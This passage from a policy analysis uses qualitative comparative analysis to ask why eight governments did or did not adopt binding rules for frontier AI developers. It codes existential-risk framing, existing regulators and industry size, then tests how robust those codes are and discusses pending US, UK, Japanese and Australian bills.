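The conditions need strict definitions, or nearly every government will meet them. All six national or EU-level authorities signed the Bletchley Declaration, so existential framing counts only if a senior official or legislator used it independently. They must have done so before the government adopted binding duties or, if it has none, before December 2026. All eight governments can pass laws of some kind, so the institutional condition is met only if, before spring 2023, regulators checked comparable products or services under a law that the government could extend to AI developers. A large frontier industry means several companies, or one very large one, training models at or near the frontier. Question marks show doubtful codes.

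| | Existential framing | Existing apparatus | Large frontier industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes: Ursula von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement to the European Parliament, September 2023 | Yes: common framework for product laws, 2008 | No: no European model known to exceed the AI Act's threshold, December 2023 |
| US federal | Yes: Vice-President Harris said AI could endanger humanity's existence, November 2023 | No?: no statute on general-purpose AI, though Biden used a wartime production law, October 2023 | Yes: by far the largest private investment in AI, 2024 |
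| California | Yes?: SB 1047 had the support of a group that warns of extinction, 2024 | No: SB 53 had to create a channel for reporting incidents, September 2025 | Yes: home of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 2025 |
| New York | Yes?: the RAISE Act's sponsors warned of mass deaths, June 2025 | No: the state had to set up a new office, December 2025 | No: no leading developer has its headquarters there, 2025 |
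| UK | Yes: Rishi Sunak spoke of losing control of AI completely, October 2023 | No: the AI Safety Institute could test models only with consent, November 2023 | Yes?: Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American owner, 2026 |
| China | No: Xi's first known mention of loss of control came in July 2026 | Yes: security assessments for online services, 2018 | Yes?: large internet companies, but models well behind American ones, August 2023 |
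| South Korea | No?: no comparable warning before the vote of December 2024 | Yes?: rules for large online services, 2019 | No: local companies trained models, but not at the frontier, December 2024 |
| Japan | No?: no comparable warning by December 2026 | No: voluntary guidelines for business, 2024 | No: local companies well behind the frontier, 2026 |

The two outcomes are whether a government has adopted binding duties on frontier developers and whether its rules name catastrophic risk.

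| | Binding duties | Catastrophic risk named |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes: duties for models with systemic risk, in force August 2025 | Yes: Recital 110, on weapons and loss of control, 2024 |
| US federal | No: Trump revoked the reporting duty in January 2025, and no statute has replaced it | No: no binding rules, December 2026 |
| California | Yes: SB 53, signed September 2025 | Yes: SB 53 defines it as harm to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage, September 2025 |
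| New York | Yes: RAISE Act, signed December 2025 | Yes: disasters on a similar scale, December 2025 |
| UK | No: no bill in the government's update of September 2026 | No: no binding rules, September 2026 |
| China | Yes?: rules for public generative AI services, August 2023 | No: the rules are about content, data and discrimination, August 2023 |
| South Korea | Yes?: Article 32, in force January 2026 | No?: "broad and serious effects", January 2026 |
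| Japan | No: AI Promotion Act without penalties, May 2025 | No: the act is mainly about promoting AI, May 2025 |

The framing codes for California and New York are doubtful because their legislators mostly described disasters that would kill dozens or hundreds of people, not extinction. For South Korea and Japan, a single overlooked speech would change the code from "no" to "yes". China's rules bind the companies that train its best models, but only when they offer a service to the public. South Korea's older internet rules were not about the safety of a technology, so whether they count as an existing apparatus is debatable.

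Whether a country is coded as having a large AI industry depends on the measure. Prabhakar and colleagues cite private AI investment in 2024 of $109.1 billion in the United States, $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in Britain. By that measure, only the United States has a large industry. But they also cite assessments from mid-2026 that put the best Chinese models three to eight months behind the best closed American ones, which suggests that investment is a poor guide to capability.

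### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A condition is necessary if the outcome never occurs without it, and sufficient if the outcome always occurs with it. Oxygen is necessary for a fire but not sufficient, or every room would be burning. Two measures from qualitative comparative analysis, a method that the sociologist Charles Ragin developed for small numbers of cases, show how close a condition comes to each:

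- Consistency = cases with both the condition and the outcome ÷ cases with the condition
- Coverage = cases with both the condition and the outcome ÷ cases with the outcome

Five of the eight governments used existential framing, and three of those five adopted binding duties, so the consistency of framing is 3/5, or 0.60. Five governments adopted binding duties in all, and three of them used existential framing, so its coverage is also 0.60. A sufficient condition has a consistency of 1 and a necessary condition has a coverage of 1, so existential framing was neither sufficient nor necessary for binding duties among these eight governments.

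| Condition | Binding duties: consistency | Binding duties: coverage | Catastrophic risk named: consistency | Catastrophic risk named: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential framing | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/3 = 1.00 |
| Existing apparatus | 3/3 = 1.00 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| Large frontier industry | 2/4 = 0.50 | 2/5 = 0.40 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| No large frontier industry | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 2/3 = 0.67 |

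On these codes, framing does not help predict which governments adopt binding duties. Three of the five governments that used it adopted them, compared with two of the three that did not use it. An existing apparatus is the best predictor, because all three governments that had one adopted binding duties. The lack of a large industry is second, with Japan as the exception.

Framing is much better at predicting what the rules cover. Three of the five governments that used existential framing have rules that name catastrophic risk, and none of the other three governments do. The pattern holds for all five governments that adopted binding duties. The EU, California and New York used existential framing and named catastrophic risk, while China and South Korea did neither. This makes sense if officials regulate for many reasons but name the dangers they have accepted warnings about.

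Existing institutions also predict timing fairly well. China's rules took effect in August 2023, the EU adopted its Act in 2024 and South Korea's parliament passed its law that December. California and New York, which had to create new arrangements, signed their laws in late 2025. But if Governor Newsom had signed SB 1047 in September 2024, California would have acted before South Korea, so one person's decision accounts for part of the pattern.

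### Which results survive recoding?

The good result for institutions depends on counting China and South Korea as having binding duties. If China's rules are too general to count and South Korea's are too weak, only the EU, California and New York have such duties, and the consistency of an existing apparatus falls from 1.00 to 0.33. Those three governments are also the ones whose rules name catastrophic risk, so framing would then predict adoption exactly as well as it predicts content.

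The good result for framing depends on how California and New York are coded. If warnings of mass deaths don't count as existential framing, framing's coverage for naming catastrophic risk falls from 1.00 to 0.33. New York's coding is also circular, because the evidence of framing comes largely from the bill whose content it is supposed to predict. California's coding is less circular because it draws on SB 1047, which came before SB 53.

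The next table gives the original scores, followed in brackets by the lowest and highest scores from every possible combination of the doubtful codes.

| Condition | Binding duties: consistency | Binding duties: coverage | Catastrophic risk named: consistency | Catastrophic risk named: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential framing | 0.60 (0.20–0.67) | 0.60 (0.20–1.00) | 0.60 (0.20–0.67) | 1.00 (0.25–1.00) |
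| Existing apparatus | 1.00 (0.25–1.00) | 0.60 (0.25–0.60) | 0.33 (0.25–0.67) | 0.33 (0.25–0.50) |
| No large frontier industry | 0.75 (0.33–0.80) | 0.60 (0.50–0.80) | 0.50 (0.33–0.75) | 0.67 (0.67–0.75) |

The findings that hold up are all negative. Existential framing is not sufficient for binding duties, because the US federal government and Britain both used it and have none. An existing apparatus is not necessary, because California and New York adopted binding duties without one. A large frontier industry does not rule out binding duties, since California has both, and the lack of one does not guarantee them, since Japan has neither. None of the four findings depends on a doubtful code.

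### Eight cases that are not independent

With only eight cases, a perfect score could be luck. There are 56 ways to choose three governments from eight, and in 10 of them all three are among the five that adopted binding duties. An existing apparatus would therefore score 1.00 about 18% of the time by chance. The same odds apply to framing's coverage of 1.00 for content, since all three governments that named catastrophic risk are among the five that used existential framing.

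Three yes-or-no conditions can combine in eight ways, and these governments cover only six. None has all three conditions, so we can't tell whether a strong regulator would bind a large local industry when officials feared extinction. The other missing combination is a large local industry without either of the other two conditions.

California, Britain and the US federal government all combine existential framing, a large industry and no existing apparatus, but only California adopted binding duties. Something outside the table, such as the low cost of SB 53 to companies, must explain the difference.

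Governments also copy one another. New York brought its law closer to California's, and IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes the Korean act as following those of the EU and Colorado. Copied laws are not separate evidence of what causes governments to adopt them. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. If New York is excluded as a copy, the consistency of framing as a predictor of binding duties falls to 0.50, while that of an existing apparatus stays at 1.00.

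The American states share a federal setting too. They legislated partly because Congress had not, and Congress could still override them. The coding is also crude, because it counts each fine as one "yes" even though South Korea's maximum is about a fiftieth of California's and the EU can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

### What published studies add

Published comparisons of national AI rules mostly describe or grade them instead of testing why they differ. Prabhakar and colleagues compared the policies of the EU and seven countries up to 15 August 2026, including all the national governments in the table. They scored each government's whole set of official documents against fixed criteria and tied every score to a specific provision. Unlike a yes-or-no code, this method can credit both a detailed voluntary framework and a vague binding law for what they contain.

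They measured written policy and did not try to explain it. They also collected figures on computing power, investment and talent but deliberately kept these out of the policy scores, so someone could use their data to test whether countries with a larger industry have weaker rules. The data cover only eight governments, chosen for variety, so the answer would have most of the limits described above.

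*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* attributes the differences in policy to institutional logic, but that logic differs in each of its three jurisdictions, so any other feature peculiar to China, for example, would fit the results equally well. The table also casts doubt on the paper's assumption that all three had securitised AI, because China adopted its main rules three years before Xi is known to have mentioned loss of control.

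Both comparisons show that the kind of apparatus a government has matters, as well as whether it has one. The EU and China both had an existing apparatus, but only the EU's rules name catastrophic risk. A yes-or-no code for existing apparatus does not capture differences in kind.

### Four undecided cases

The undecided cases are a better test because we can state the predictions before we know the results. Japan and Australia have announced binding duties but have not passed them. Neither country has a large frontier industry, and neither government has used existential framing much. The US federal government and Britain have both used that framing, and both have AI companies to protect.

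The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that it would make developers of the largest models publish plans for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside reviews. The bill grew out of a draft that defined catastrophic risk as a danger to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in damage, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports. California's SB 53 uses the same figures, so Congress may be copying a state law it could override.

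The bill's prospects changed in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bill's Democratic author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it and might go ahead without her Republican partner. Her new version would override only weaker state laws and would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. President Trump could still veto it.

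If framing matters most, the United States and Britain should pass binding duties before Japan and Australia. If governments mainly protect their own companies, Japan and Australia should pass them first. If institutions matter most, there is little reason to expect any of the four to act quickly, since each would need new powers. If all four passed strict laws within a year or so, none of the three explanations would have predicted it well, and a shared cause such as the incidents of 2026 would be more likely.
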